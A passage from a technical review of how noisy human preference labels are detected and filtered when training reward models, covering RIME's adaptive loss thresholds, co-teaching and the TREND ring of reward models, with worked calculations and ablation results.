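On that assumption, 100 pairs contain 20 flips. Removing the 20 pairs with the largest values of the new loss takes out 12 flips and leaves 8 among the remaining 80 pairs, or 10 per cent noise. Removing the 20 with the largest DPO loss takes out about 7 flips and leaves 16.5 per cent noise.

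The difference is large once the discarded labels are taken into account. Each original label is worth k(1 − 2ε′)² clean labels, which is 0.51 after filtering with the new loss and 0.36 after filtering with DPO. Without any filter it is also 0.36, so filtering with DPO gained nothing, even though it found flips at well above the chance rate.

These numbers come from one model and one dataset, and they cover only the flips that Liang and colleagues added. The Reddit labels already contained errors, so some of the discarded pairs counted as clean were probably mislabeled too.

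Counts like these are valuable because a filter can improve training without finding wrong labels. *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) removes the hardest and most ambiguous pairs from DPO training. In the paper's experiments, toxicity fell from 6.3 per cent with DPO to between 2.3 and 2.6 per cent, and the average reward rose from 1.55 to between 1.66 and 1.68. The removed labels may have been wrong, or they may have been correct but on pairs that the model could not yet learn from.

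### Which model should supply the score

Scoring pairs with the model in training takes the least extra computation, because training already computes its loss on every pair. RIME, for example, sets its threshold on the predictions of the reward model it is training. But the model learns from the same labels it scores, so the loss is small for a flipped label it has memorised and large for a correct label that contradicts one of its mistakes. Co-teaching tries to limit this problem by having two networks choose examples for each other.

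A language model without preference training is little use for judging labels. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, scored pairs by how much more predictable the rejected text was to the model than the preferred text, averaged over each text's tokens. On a cleaned version of HH-RLHF with 20 per cent of the labels flipped, Llama-2-7B's scores before preference training had nearly the same distribution for clean and flipped pairs, centred on zero.

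Kong and colleagues therefore trained a separate copy of the model on about 50 pairs with verified labels. The scores then formed two groups, but these overlapped a lot. The researchers reduced the overlap by training the copy further on the pairs with the most extreme scores, after reversing the labels that looked flipped. Fifty verified pairs are a tiny fraction of a large dataset, but they would use a tenth of a 500-query budget, or more if each pair needs several raters.

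An external reward model has not learned from the labels under test, so it has not memorised their errors. It uses no queries if a suitable one already exists, and it needs to score each response only once. Liang and colleagues object to the extra computation and point out that such a model may be wrong in specialised domains. There may be no such model for a new robot task.

Published error rates for reward models, measured against mostly human labels, range from 21 to 37 per cent. Suppose a model errs on 25 per cent of pairs, independently of the labellers, and the filter drops every label the model contradicts. At 20 per cent noise, the filter keeps 65 per cent of the labels and cuts the noise to about 8 per cent, raising the value per original label from 0.36 to 0.47. At 10 per cent noise, the value falls from 0.64 to 0.60, because the filter discards a quarter of the correct labels to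 remove a small number of flipped ones.

It is optimistic to assume that the reward model and the labellers make independent errors. If both are biased towards long answers, the filter keeps the mistakes they share. Every remaining label matches the reward model's preference, so the filtered data can no longer be used to correct the reward model's errors.

An ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task, can show whether a prediction near 50 per cent reflects a close pair or an unfamiliar one. If five models all predict about 55 per cent, the pair is probably close. If their predictions range from 10 to 95 per cent, the models have not learned enough about the pair, and neither its clarity nor its agreement score is reliable. Training five models takes about five times as much compute, which is far more practical for the small reward models in simulated control than for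 language models. If label errors follow a pattern, the models also tend to learn the same errors. Gao and colleagues mention ensembles as another way to estimate confidence but did not test them.

### Scores based on stability and neighbours

A small margin can mean that a pair is hard or that its label is wrong. To help separate these cases, *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) measures how stable each pair's margin is. The method shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average margin of a batch, then gives less weight in training to pairs whose own margins drop sharply.

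When 20 per cent of labels were flipped at random, the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs had 30.1 per cent flipped labels, compared with 16.9 per cent in the highest-weighted fifth. Discarding the lowest fifth would leave 17.5 per cent noise, and the remaining data would be slightly less useful than the full set. The signal is therefore too weak for selection, and Cho and colleagues use it only to adjust weights. Using it also roughly doubles the time per training step.

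Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that filters based on high loss assume errors are equally likely everywhere, when they are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts. Their method takes ratings of single responses and compares each one with the reward model's predictions for responses of similar meaning, using text representations from a frozen language model to measure similarity. Training then matches a fixed share of the ratings to predictions so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, and leaves out the ratings that fit their neighbours worst. Because the representations stay fixed, the reward model cannot make a wrong rating look consistent by changing which responses count as similar. However, if labellers make the same mistake on a whole group of similar responses, those ratings would still look consistent.

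Pan and colleagues also ran Cleanlab, a tool that looks for label errors, on public datasets. It flagged 6 per cent of the ratings in UltraFeedback and 39 per cent in HH-RLHF, whereas reward models had contradicted about 25 per cent of the preference labels in each. Ratings and preferences are different kinds of label, but the mismatch is a reason not to use the share of flagged labels as an estimate of the noise rate.

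## Setting the cutoff during online reinforcement learning

A score ranks the labels from most to least suspicious, but a filter also needs a cutoff. Choosing one is harder in online learning than for a fixed dataset, because the scores keep shifting as the agent's behaviour changes and the reward model retrains. RIME therefore adjusts its cutoff during training. It calculates the cutoff from the losses, so unlike Co-teaching it does not need the noise rate as an input.

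### The training cycle

RIME adds a filter to PEBBLE's training cycle. Cheng and colleagues run these steps for each batch of queries:

1. The algorithm selects clip pairs on which three separately initialised reward networks disagree, collects labels for them and adds these to the store of all labels so far.
2. It computes the loss of every stored label, old or new, under the current reward model.
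3. It keeps each label whose loss is below a lower threshold.
4. It reverses each label whose loss is above a much higher upper threshold, and keeps the reversed version.
5. It leaves out the labels in between.
6. It trains the reward model on the kept and reversed labels, and records the largest loss among them for use in the next lower threshold.
7. It updates the stored rewards and lets the agent practise, as PEBBLE does.

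The filter can change each of these decisions as training continues. Suppose a labeller names the wrong clip in a clear pair. At first the reward model has little data on such pairs and gives the label a 40 per cent probability (a loss of 0.92), so the filter keeps the label. After more training the probability falls to 10 per cent (a loss of 2.30), and the filter leaves the label out. If the probability later falls below 0.1 per cent, the filter reverses the label and returns the pair to training. A correct label that the filter leaves out early on, because the model wrongly gives it a low probability, can also return once the model improves.

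On the walking task with 1,000 labels, the queries come in ten batches of 100. The reward model makes only about 150 to 200 training passes in the whole run, so the filter has little time to recover from a bad start.

### Where the lower threshold comes from

RIME's formulas compare the label with the model's prediction using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a label that names a winner, the KL divergence equals the cross-entropy loss.

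Suppose that every correct label has a loss of at most ρ. The model then gives the correct answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ) on every pair. There are only two answers, so the wrong one has a probability of at most 1 − exp(−ρ), and a flipped label must have a loss of at least

−ln(1 − exp(−ρ)).

When ρ is small, this is close to −ln ρ + ρ/2. RIME uses that approximation as the base of its lower threshold, in the form

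base = −ln ρ + αρ,

where α can be anything up to 0.5. Cheng and colleagues set it to 0.5 throughout.

| Largest loss of a correct label, ρ | Lowest probability of a correct label | Smallest possible loss of a flipped label | RIME's base threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 82% | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| 0.69 (ln 2) | 50% | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 1.00 | 37% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 2.00 | 14% | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 5.00 | 0.7% | 0.01 | 0.89 |

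At ρ = 0.2, correct labels have losses of up to 0.2 and flipped labels have losses of 1.71 or more, so any cutoff between those values separates them perfectly. The two limits meet at ρ = ln 2, and above that the ranges overlap. At ρ = 1, for example, a label with a loss of 0.7 could be correct or flipped, so no cutoff is guaranteed to separate the two groups.

A loss below ln 2 means that the model gives the correct label a probability above 50 per cent. The guarantee therefore holds only if the model ranks every pair correctly, which is a demanding condition for a reward model trained on a few hundred noisy labels. If labellers may declare ties, the condition can never hold, because the best possible prediction for a tie is 50/50, which has a cross-entropy loss of ln 2.

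The proof also assumes that the model is as accurate on the pairs with flipped labels as on the others. A model that has trained on some of those flips may well be less accurate on those pairs. Nobody can observe ρ directly, since that would require knowing which labels are correct. In place of ρ, RIME uses the largest loss among the labels it used in the last update, so a single flipped label among them can set the next threshold.

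As ρ grows, the exact bound keeps falling towards zero, but the approximate formula reaches its minimum of 0.31 at ρ = 2 and then rises. RIME sets ρ to infinity for the first batch because it has no earlier batch to measure, so the formula gives an infinite threshold and the filter keeps every label. The exact bound would give a threshold of zero and reject them all. Keeping every label at first is sensible, and Co-teaching does the same, but here this results from the approximation, not the theorem. The rise can also do harm later. If one badly fitted label in the training set has a loss of 10, the base threshold becomes 2.70, and labels with a probability as low as 7 per cent pass.

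### Tolerance for unfamiliar behaviour

Correct labels on unfamiliar behaviour can have large losses too. When an agent that could only stand takes its first steps, a filter that used only the base threshold could discard the labels on those clips, although they are the ones the reward model most needs. To make room for them, Cheng and colleagues add a third term:

lower threshold = −ln ρ + αρ + β × s.

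Here, s is the standard deviation of the losses across the labels. Unfamiliar behaviour tends to make the losses fluctuate, which raises s and loosens the filter. The weight β starts at 3 and falls by a fixed amount k with each training pass until it reaches 1, so the filter is loosest when the reward model has learned the least.

Suppose ρ = 1 and s = 0.5. The base is 0.5, and the full threshold falls from 2.0 at β = 3 to 1.0 at β = 1. As the threshold falls, the predicted probability a label needs to pass rises from 13.5 per cent to 37 per cent. If the agent then discovers a new gait and s doubles to 1.0 with β still at 1, the threshold rises to 1.5 and the required probability drops to 22 per cent.

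Because the same threshold applies to every label, the tolerance for new behaviour also loosens the filter for flips on familiar pairs. Flips themselves also widen the spread of losses, which raises the threshold. If every correct label in the separable case above has a loss of exactly 0.2 and every flip a loss of 1.71, the standard deviation is 0.45 at 10 per cent noise and 0.69 at 30 per cent. Even with β at its minimum, the thresholds would be 2.16 and 2.40, and every flip would pass. Real flips on clear pairs often have much larger losses, but the example shows that the tolerance term can undo the separation that the theorem provides, and more so at higher noise rates.

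A threshold that varied from pair to pair could in principle avoid the problem. Cheng and colleagues tried one, using the disagreement among the three reward networks in place of s, so that only unfamiliar pairs received extra tolerance. They also tried both terms together, and no tolerance term. On the walking task with 30 per cent noise, s alone gave the best results over ten runs. They suggest that disagreement changes too sharply with each new batch, which makes the filter accept new labels too readily. RIME probably adds to this by querying the pairs on which the networks disagree.

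### Fixed and moving cutoffs

Cheng and colleagues also compared the moving threshold with fixed ones on two tasks at 30 per cent noise. The walking task used 1,000 labels and was scored by its return. Button Press, in which a robot arm learns to press a button, used 20,000 labels and was scored by the percentage of successful attempts. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs.

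| Lower threshold | Probability a label needs | Walking, return | Button Press, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 98 ± 92 | 37 ± 45 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 179 ± 165 | 65 ± 26 |
| 0.9 | 41% | 256 ± 88 | 58 ± 42 |
| 1.1 | 33% | 468 ± 186 | 49 ± 38 |
| 1.3 | 27% | 325 ± 79 | 57 ± 34 |
| Moving (RIME) | Varies | 741 ± 139 | 80 ± 28 |

The strictest cutoff nearly stopped the walking figure from learning. A new reward model predicts close to 50 per cent for many pairs, which gives either label a loss of about 0.69. With a cutoff of 0.5, the filter rejects both correct and flipped labels on such pairs, so the model gets little data to learn from.

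The moving threshold settled at 0.97 on the walking task, which means a label needs a probability of 38 per cent to be kept. Fixed cutoffs of 0.9 and 1.1 are close to that value but did much worse, so most of the moving threshold's advantage must come from the earlier phase, when it was looser. Cheng and colleagues did not test fixed cutoffs above 1.3, and a looser one might have narrowed the gap.

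On Button Press, the threshold settled at 0.71, and the fixed cutoff of 0.7 came within 15 points of RIME, a difference smaller than its standard error of 17 points. A moving cutoff may matter less when labels are plentiful, because the early batches are then a small part of the total.

Both final thresholds are somewhat strict. If the model's probabilities were accurate, then at 30 per cent noise a label with a loss of 1.20 would be as likely right as wrong. Both thresholds are below 1.20, so RIME ends up rejecting some labels that are probably right, though this does little harm at this noise rate.

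### Reversing the most suspect labels

The upper threshold stays fixed at 3 ln 10, or 6.91, which a label exceeds only when the model gives it a probability below 1 in 1,000. If the model's probabilities were accurate and 30 per cent of labels were wrong, such a label would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of being correct. Even with a threshold of 1 in 100, only about 2 per cent of the reversed labels would have been correct. The stricter threshold leaves a margin in case the model is overconfident.

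The reward network's output for each time step lies between −1 and 1, and a clip has 50 steps, so an average difference of 0.14 per step is enough to put two clips' total rewards 6.9 apart. A small but consistent error in the reward model can therefore easily lead to an overconfident, nearly certain prediction about which clip is better.

It is not obvious why reversing labels should help much, because the model already gives each reversed label a probability above 99.9 per cent, and the gradient of its loss with respect to the score gap is below 0.001 in magnitude. Cheng and colleagues argue that reversal uses pairs that would otherwise be discarded and makes the model's predictions more confident. Their published loss may strengthen the effect, because it averages over the kept labels and the reversed labels separately, then adds the two averages. With 500 kept labels and five reversed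 ones, each reversed label counts 100 times as much as a kept one.

Greater confidence is useful only if the model is right. If its predictions are wrong for a whole type of behaviour, it will reverse correct labels on that behaviour and train on the reversed labels.

### The warm start

RIME's other component addresses a problem that arises before filtering begins. During exploration, the agent learns a policy for moving in varied ways. When the queries begin, PEBBLE keeps this policy but resets the critic, the network that estimates long-run return and guides the policy's updates. The new critic learns from a reward model trained on a single batch of noisy labels, so its estimates are poor and push the policy away from what it learned during exploration.

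Cheng and colleagues observed the resulting drop in performance on the walking task and the four-legged robot, both with 30 per cent noise. The drop uses up queries as well as training time, because labellers have to judge clips of clumsy movement until the agent recovers.

To fix this, RIME also trains the reward model during exploration, to predict the agent's novelty reward. This reward is the logarithm of the distance between the current state and the k-th nearest state already visited. To fit it into the network's output range, RIME subtracts the mean, divides by three standard deviations and clips the result to between −1 and 1. A state whose novelty reward is one standard deviation above the mean therefore has a target of 0.33.

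When the queries begin, the policy, critic and reward model carry over. They have all trained on the same reward, so the critic no longer needs a reset. In the experiments, the drop became smaller and the agent recovered faster.

Cheng and colleagues give a second reason for the warm start: the filter should work better with a reward model that has learned something than with one whose weights are random. This argument is weaker, because novel movement is not necessarily good walking. Novelty may roughly match good performance on tasks that require lively movement, since a figure lying on the floor keeps revisiting the same few states. For a task such as standing still, the warm start could favour the wrong clips.

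It could also trigger reversals too early. If two clips differ in average novelty by about 0.4 standard deviations, a warm-started model places them 6.9 apart, and the upper threshold would reverse a label favoring the less novel clip in the first batch. The lower threshold is infinite at that point, so under the published formulas the pair would enter training with both the original and the reversed label.

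### What each component adds

Cheng and colleagues removed components from RIME and reran it to separate their contributions. With all of them removed, the algorithm is plain PEBBLE. On the walking task, the agent had 500 labels at 10 per cent noise and 1,000 at 30 per cent. On Button Press, it had 10,000 and 20,000 at the same noise levels. Each entry gives the average and standard deviation of five runs.

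| Components | Walking, 10% noise | Walking, 30% noise | Button Press, 10% noise | Button Press, 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 749 ± 123 | 431 ± 157 | 93.1 ± 10.6 | 22.0 ± 13.8 |
| Warm start | 821 ± 93 | 483 ± 144 | 92.7 ± 11.8 | 25.8 ± 16.2 |
| Both thresholds | 688 ± 148 | 457 ± 190 | 97.2 ± 4.6 | 64.7 ± 26.5 |
| Warm start, upper threshold | 886 ± 70 | 492 ± 188 | 89.8 ± 11.5 | 35.1 ± 24.1 |
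| Warm start, lower threshold | 842 ± 107 | 693 ± 167 | 96.9 ± 4.0 | 51.4 ± 30.0 |
| All three | 909 ± 132 | 741 ± 139 | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 80.0 ± 27.7 |

The spreads are so large that only the biggest differences are informative. At 30 per cent noise, the standard error of the difference between two averages is about 100 on the walking task and 17 on Button Press.

The evidence is strongest for the lower threshold. Removing it cut RIME's return on the walking task by 249 points and its success rate on Button Press by 45 percentage points, both about two and a half standard errors. With the warm start and the upper threshold but no lower one, return on the walking task was 492, slightly more than with the best fixed cutoff, so a badly chosen cutoff can be worse than none.

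The warm start mattered most when labels were scarce. Removing it lowered performance by 284 points on the walking task at 30 per cent noise, but by only 15 percentage points on Button Press, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues explain that a reward model with few labels needs more rounds of queries to get past the initial drop.

The results also give some support to the claim that the warm start helps the filter. On the walking task, the warm start added 284 points with the thresholds and 52 without them at 30 per cent noise, and 221 with and 72 without at 10 per cent noise. If it only repaired the drop, it should have added about as much with the thresholds as without them. With five runs per entry, the pattern is only suggestive.

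The evidence for label reversal is weaker. Adding the upper threshold to the other two components raised the average in all four columns, but at 30 per cent noise the gains were only 48 points on the walking task and 29 percentage points on Button Press, both less than two standard errors.

At 10 per cent noise there was less to gain, since plain PEBBLE already succeeded in 93 per cent of attempts on Button Press. On the walking task, the two thresholds without a warm start scored 61 points below plain PEBBLE. This gap could be chance, but it fits the earlier calculation for low noise rates.

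The study measures the agents' performance, but not how many flipped labels the thresholds catch or how many correct labels they discard. Part of the lower threshold's benefit may therefore come from something other than finding flipped labels.

An independent rerun reproduced only some of RIME's results. Li and colleagues used the same number of labels, batch size and exploration steps as the original on the walking task with 30 per cent random flips, but RIME's average return over five runs was 363 ± 177, against 741 in the original. Plain PEBBLE did better than RIME in the rerun, at 535 ± 281. The gap between the two RIME averages is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance and probably comes from some difference in the code or the unreported settings. On the four-legged robot with 30 per cent noise, the rerun gave 313 ± 194, almost the same as the original 301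 ± 184.

### Choosing the settings

RIME removes the need to enter a noise rate but asks for several other numbers.

| Setting | Published value | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| α, the weight of ρ in the base threshold | 0.5 | A looser filter, mainly when ρ is large |
| β at the start | 3 | More tolerance in the early batches |
| β at the end | 1 | A looser filter for the rest of training |
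| k, the fall in β per training pass | 1/30 for locomotion, 1/300 for robot arms | An earlier end to the extra tolerance |
| Upper threshold | 3 ln 10 | Fewer reversed labels |
| Exploration steps before the first query | 9,000 (2,000 for the running task) | A longer warm start |

Cheng and colleagues varied most of these on the walking task with 1,000 labels and 30 per cent noise. The best α was 0.5, the value from the theory. The best starting value of β between 1 and 10 was 3, and the best of four values of k was 1/30. An upper threshold of 4 ln 10, or one chance in 10,000, worked better on this task than the published 3 ln 10, which they chose as a compromise across tasks.

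Selecting Likely-Clean Preference Labels reports that its method is sensitive to the tolerance schedule, and recommends that β reach its minimum after a third to a half of the training passes. With the published values, β gets there after 60 of the 150 to 200 passes. If β started at 10 and k stayed at 1/30, β would need 270 passes to reach its minimum and would still be between 3 and 5 when training ended. A higher starting value therefore needs a larger k. The robot-arm tasks need a smaller k because they use many more batches of queries.

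These tests used the simulator's true reward to identify the best setting, and they ran on the same task and noise rate as some of the main results. A user with human labellers has no true reward. Each trial would also need new labels, because changing the setting changes the agent's behaviour and therefore the clips to be labelled. Trying four values of one setting on the walking task would take 4,000 queries with one run per value. It is more realistic to tune on a similar simulated task with a scripted labeller, or to keep the published values.

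Two later studies reuse the thresholds on machine-generated labels. An early version of *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) labelled clips with a model that measures how well camera images match a written description of the task. It used RIME's rules to keep or reverse these labels, and people judged a random sample of the pairs between the two thresholds. The method matched or exceeded earlier methods on five robot-arm tasks with about half as many human labels.

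The successor method, from *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), keeps RIME's robot-arm values for α, β, k and the upper threshold. After an initial 250 reliable labels, it gathers 128 machine-labelled pairs at a time and sends up to 32 pairs from the uncertain band to a reliable labeller. It matched PEBBLE with half as many reliable labels on most of the eight tasks, and with 63 to 80 per cent fewer on the harder ones.

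Performance fell when Ghosh and colleagues chose the pairs for the reliable labeller at random. But that variant also dropped the filter on the machine labels, so the comparison does not show whether the uncertain band is the best source of pairs for that labeller. The studies suggest RIME's settings are usable on similar tasks, though neither tests alternatives.

Several quantities that the algorithm already computes can reveal a poor setting without access to the true reward:

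- The filter keeps fewer than half the labels long after β has reached its minimum. If most labels are correct, a good filter should keep most of them, so the threshold is probably too strict or the reward model too poor to judge.
- The filter keeps nearly every label although an audit found many errors. The end value of β may be too high.
- ρ stays well above 0.69. Correct and flipped labels may then have overlapping losses, and the base threshold no longer has a guarantee behind it.
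- ρ falls close to zero while the reward model's accuracy on verified pairs stays flat. The model may be memorising flips that passed the filter. At ρ = 0.05 the base threshold is 3.02, so labels with a probability of only 5 per cent can pass.
- The filter reverses many labels in the first few batches, when the reward model has little evidence for such confidence.
- The lower threshold exceeds the upper one. With ρ = 1 and β = 3, this happens once the standard deviation of the losses passes 2.1, and some pairs then enter training with both labels. Capping the lower threshold would prevent it.

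Sometimes poor returns come from the labels rather than the thresholds. With 1,000 labels and the published settings, RIME's average return on the walking task fell from 647 at 35 per cent noise to 164 at 45 per cent. When Cheng and colleagues gave it 10,000 labels at 45 per cent noise, the return rose only to 313.

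## Keeping the selector from confirming its own mistakes

RIME uses its reward model to select the labels that the model is then trained on. If the model scores some kind of behaviour wrongly, the filter drops correct labels on that behaviour and keeps wrong ones. Training on the selected labels strengthens the mistake and makes the next selection worse. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, call this confirmation bias. The usual remedies are to select labels with a different model, or to use information that does not depend on the model, such as expert demonstrations or labels known to be right.

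### Three rounds of self-selection

Suppose a reward model is learning to judge walking. In each round it receives ten labels and trains on the six with the smallest losses. Four labels compare standing with falling, and all four are correct. The other six compare striding with shuffling. Striding is better, but two of those six labels are flipped.

The model gives standing a 90 per cent probability of being preferred, so the four standing labels have a loss of 0.11 and always pass. A few unlucky early labels have left its probability for striding at 45 per cent, slightly on the wrong side of 50. The example assumes that training then lowers this probability to 25 per cent and then to 10 per cent.

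| Round | Probability for striding | Loss of a correct striding label | Loss of a flip | Average loss of the six kept labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 10% | 2.30 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

In every round the filter keeps the four standing labels and both flips, and drops all four correct striding labels. This raises the noise rate from 20 per cent among the original ten labels to 33 per cent among the six it keeps. Meanwhile the training loss falls as the model fits the kept labels better, which can be mistaken for progress.

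Without a filter, the model would have trained on four labels for striding and two against, and moved towards 67 per cent. With a filter and a starting probability of 55 per cent, it would have kept two correct striding labels and no flips. A ten-point difference in starting probability therefore decides whether the filter helps or harms, which is one reason for RIME's warm start. In online learning, a harmful filter also makes later data worse, because the agent practises shuffling and later clips contain fewer good strides.

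### Two networks that choose for each other

Co-teaching trains two networks on the same small batches. In each batch, each network picks the examples on which its own loss is smallest, and the other network updates on them. Han and colleagues start the networks from different random weights and expect them to make different mistakes, so that one can filter out errors the other would keep.

Suppose a second network joins the walking example and starts at 55 per cent for striding. It passes two correct striding labels to the first network, which moves towards striding. The first network passes back its two flips, which push the second towards shuffling. If both cross 50 per cent, they have swapped preferences, and the next exchange pushes each of them back. The networks still train on the flips, but neither trains on the same mistake three times running. Han and colleagues also argue that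 the receiving network will partly resist the errors, because networks learn regular patterns before irregular ones.

If both networks start at 45 per cent, both pick the flips and the exchange changes nothing.

Han and colleagues compared co-teaching with a single network that selects its own examples. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Label errors | No selection | Self-selection | Co-teaching |
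|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over the other classes | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 50%, spread over the other classes | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 45%, always to one particular class | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

The exchange helped most when all the mislabeled examples in a class had the same wrong label and correct labels only narrowly outnumbered them. Heavy noise in preference data resembles that case, since each pair has only one possible wrong label.

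The two networks start with different weights but soon become similar. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, measured the gap between the networks' predictions on handwritten digits and found that it shrank as co-teaching went on. Once the networks agree, exchanging examples amounts to self-selection with twice the computation. Yu and colleagues therefore kept the networks different by discarding every example on which they predicted the same class and exchanging the smallest-loss examples among the rest.

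That remedy would leave few labels to train on when the budget is small. Two reward models that each rank 80 per cent of pairs correctly, with independent errors, disagree on 32 per cent of them, so only 160 of 500 labels would remain before the loss filter removed any. With preference pairs, a label on a disputed pair must agree with one model and contradict the other, so each model would train mostly on labels that contradict its own rankings.

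### Peer selection for language models

Zhang and colleagues applied co-teaching to reward models for text. They also sorted the training pairs by reward margin before each pass, largest first, so that the two models would learn at a similar pace. The table gives results after training on HH-RLHF with 40 per cent of the labels flipped. RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score.

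| Training method | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model, all labels | 64.4% |
| One model, self-selection | 67.6% |
| One model, all labels, easy pairs first | 71.5% |
| Two models, peer selection | 72.3% |
| Two models, peer selection, easy pairs first | 74.4% |

Self-selection beat ordinary training but did worse than sorting the pairs and keeping them all. Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit of sorting by noting that both models' early judgements already reflect the noisy labels, so a model that becomes less accurate can pass its errors to the other. This seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' advice to keep the networks different from each other, but both can hold if the models are about equally accurate and make errors on different pairs.

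Having a second model does not explain the whole gain. With no added flips, an ensemble of two independently trained models scored 68.8 per cent, while the two collaborating models scored 76.4 and 77.6 per cent individually. A pair of collaborating three-billion-parameter models took 2.6 times as much computation as one such model. A single seven-billion-parameter model took 2.3 times as much as a single three-billion-parameter model and scored 73.0 per cent, compared with 77.2 per cent for the better model in the pair.

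Peer selection made flips only slightly easier to detect. At 40 per cent noise, flips made up 83 per cent of the highest-loss 40 per cent of pairs after collaborative training, compared with 78 per cent after ordinary training. Out of every 100 labels, discarding the 40 with the highest loss would leave about 7 wrong labels instead of 9.

### TREND: three reward models in a ring

PEBBLE and RIME already train three reward networks to make the learned reward more stable, so peer selection needs no extra networks in simulated control. Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *TREND*, build on PEBBLE and arrange its three networks in a ring. They also give the agent a few expert demonstrations of the task. Training works as follows:

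1. The agent learns to imitate the demonstrations. This replaces PEBBLE's initial search for unfamiliar states.
2. The algorithm queries pairs on which the three reward models disagree.
3. Each reward model computes its loss on every pair in a training batch and picks the 60 per cent with the smallest losses.
4. Model 1 passes its picks to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1. Each updates on the pairs it receives.
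5. The agent practises against the learned reward and continues to imitate the demonstrations. They supply half of its training data at first, falling to a quarter over the first 50,000 time steps.

Huang and colleagues choose three models partly because an odd number avoids ties, but there is no vote, because each model trains on labels selected by a single neighbour in the ring. If only model 1 ranks shuffling higher, it passes the flipped labels to model 2, while models 2 and 3 pass on correct labels. If one exchange is enough to change a model's ranking, the mistake moves around the ring and each model trains on it in one round out of three, or in two out of three if two models start with the mistake.

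To keep the models different, Huang and colleagues give each one different starting weights and a different order of pairs. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that such differences can fade.

The demonstrations train the policy, not the reward models, so they affect the selector only indirectly, through the agent's clips. An agent that can already perform part of the task produces more informative comparisons, and continued imitation stops it from following a mistaken reward too far.

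### What the robot-arm experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested TREND on three tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They used one demonstration for Button Press, two for Drawer Open and three for Hammer. A scripted labeller flipped 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the labels at random. Each result is the average of five runs with different random seeds.

TREND had the highest success rate on every task at every noise level. At 40 per cent noise, it succeeded in over 80 per cent of attempts on all three tasks. PEBBLE and RIME, even with the same demonstrations, trailed it at that noise level by nearly 40 percentage points on Button Press, 60 on Drawer Open and 70 on Hammer.

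On Button Press at 40 per cent noise, a separate comparison shows what each component adds:

| Method | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|
| PEBBLE | Near-total failure |
| PEBBLE with peer selection | 40% |
| PEBBLE with peer selection and one demonstration | 90% |

A demonstration without peer selection prevented total failure but did not produce good performance. Both components therefore matter, and the demonstration added at least as much as peer selection. This breakdown is available only for Button Press, the easiest of the three tasks.

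To isolate the effect of the exchange, Huang and colleagues had each reward model train on its own smallest-loss pairs instead. On Hammer at 40 per cent noise, this did better than PEBBLE but worse than the ring. Zhang and colleagues found the same ranking with text, so the result is more convincing than if it came from a single task.

### How clean the selected labels were

Huang and colleagues also measured the clean label ratio, the share of correct labels among those used for training. On Hammer at 40 per cent noise, it was about 80 per cent with peer selection. For every 100 labels, the effect is as follows:

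| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Kept | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Discarded | 12 | 28 | 40 |

The filter removes 70 per cent of the wrong labels and loses 20 per cent of the right ones. The 60 kept labels are worth about 22 clean ones by the earlier effective-label calculation, compared with 4 for the original 100. This calculation overstates the benefit because the 12 remaining errors are not random. The comparison was with PEBBLE, which keeps every label, so it does not show whether peers choose cleaner labels than a model would choose for itself.

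The 60 per cent selection rate matches the share of correct labels at 40 per cent noise. Huang and colleagues varied the rate from 50 to 65 per cent on Hammer and found that performance was fairly stable but could fall at either end of that range. They recommend setting the rate to the estimated share of clean labels, so TREND needs a noise estimate. At 20 per cent noise, a 60 per cent selection rate discards at least 20 of every 80 correct labels.

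When labels are plentiful, it can help to discard a somewhat larger share of them than the noise rate. On handwritten digits with 45 per cent of labels flipped to one particular class, Han and colleagues reached 88 per cent accuracy by dropping a share equal to the noise rate. Accuracy rose to 98 per cent when they dropped 1.25 times that share, but fell to 69 per cent when they dropped 1.5 times that share.

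### Labels from a vision-language model

A machine labeller's errors may follow patterns that random flips don't reproduce, so Huang and colleagues also used labels from the 2024 model Gemini 1.5 Flash, which compared pictures of the robot's behaviour. On the Drawer Open task, 36.4 per cent of its labels were wrong. An existing method that trained on them without a filter succeeded about 20 per cent of the time, or 40 per cent with one demonstration, while TREND succeeded about 90 per cent of the time.

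On the other two tasks, Gemini's error rate was as high as 50 per cent, which leaves no signal for a selector to recover, and both methods performed poorly. A newer model might label these tasks more accurately. The success on Drawer Open is encouraging because the errors were real, but it is only one task.

### Demonstrations belong in the budget

A count of queries leaves out the work of producing demonstrations. If answering a query takes five seconds and producing a demonstration takes five minutes, including setting up the controls, each demonstration takes as long as 60 queries, and the three for Hammer take as long as 180. That is under 2 per cent of a 10,000-query budget but 36 per cent of a 500-query one. A fair comparison would give the other methods either the demonstrations, as Huang and colleagues did, or the equivalent number of extra labels.

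Demonstrations also require someone who can perform the task, which may be impractical for behaviour such as the hopper's backflip. TREND would then have to rely on peer selection alone, which succeeded only 40 per cent of the time on the easiest task.

### Trusted labels: CleanRM

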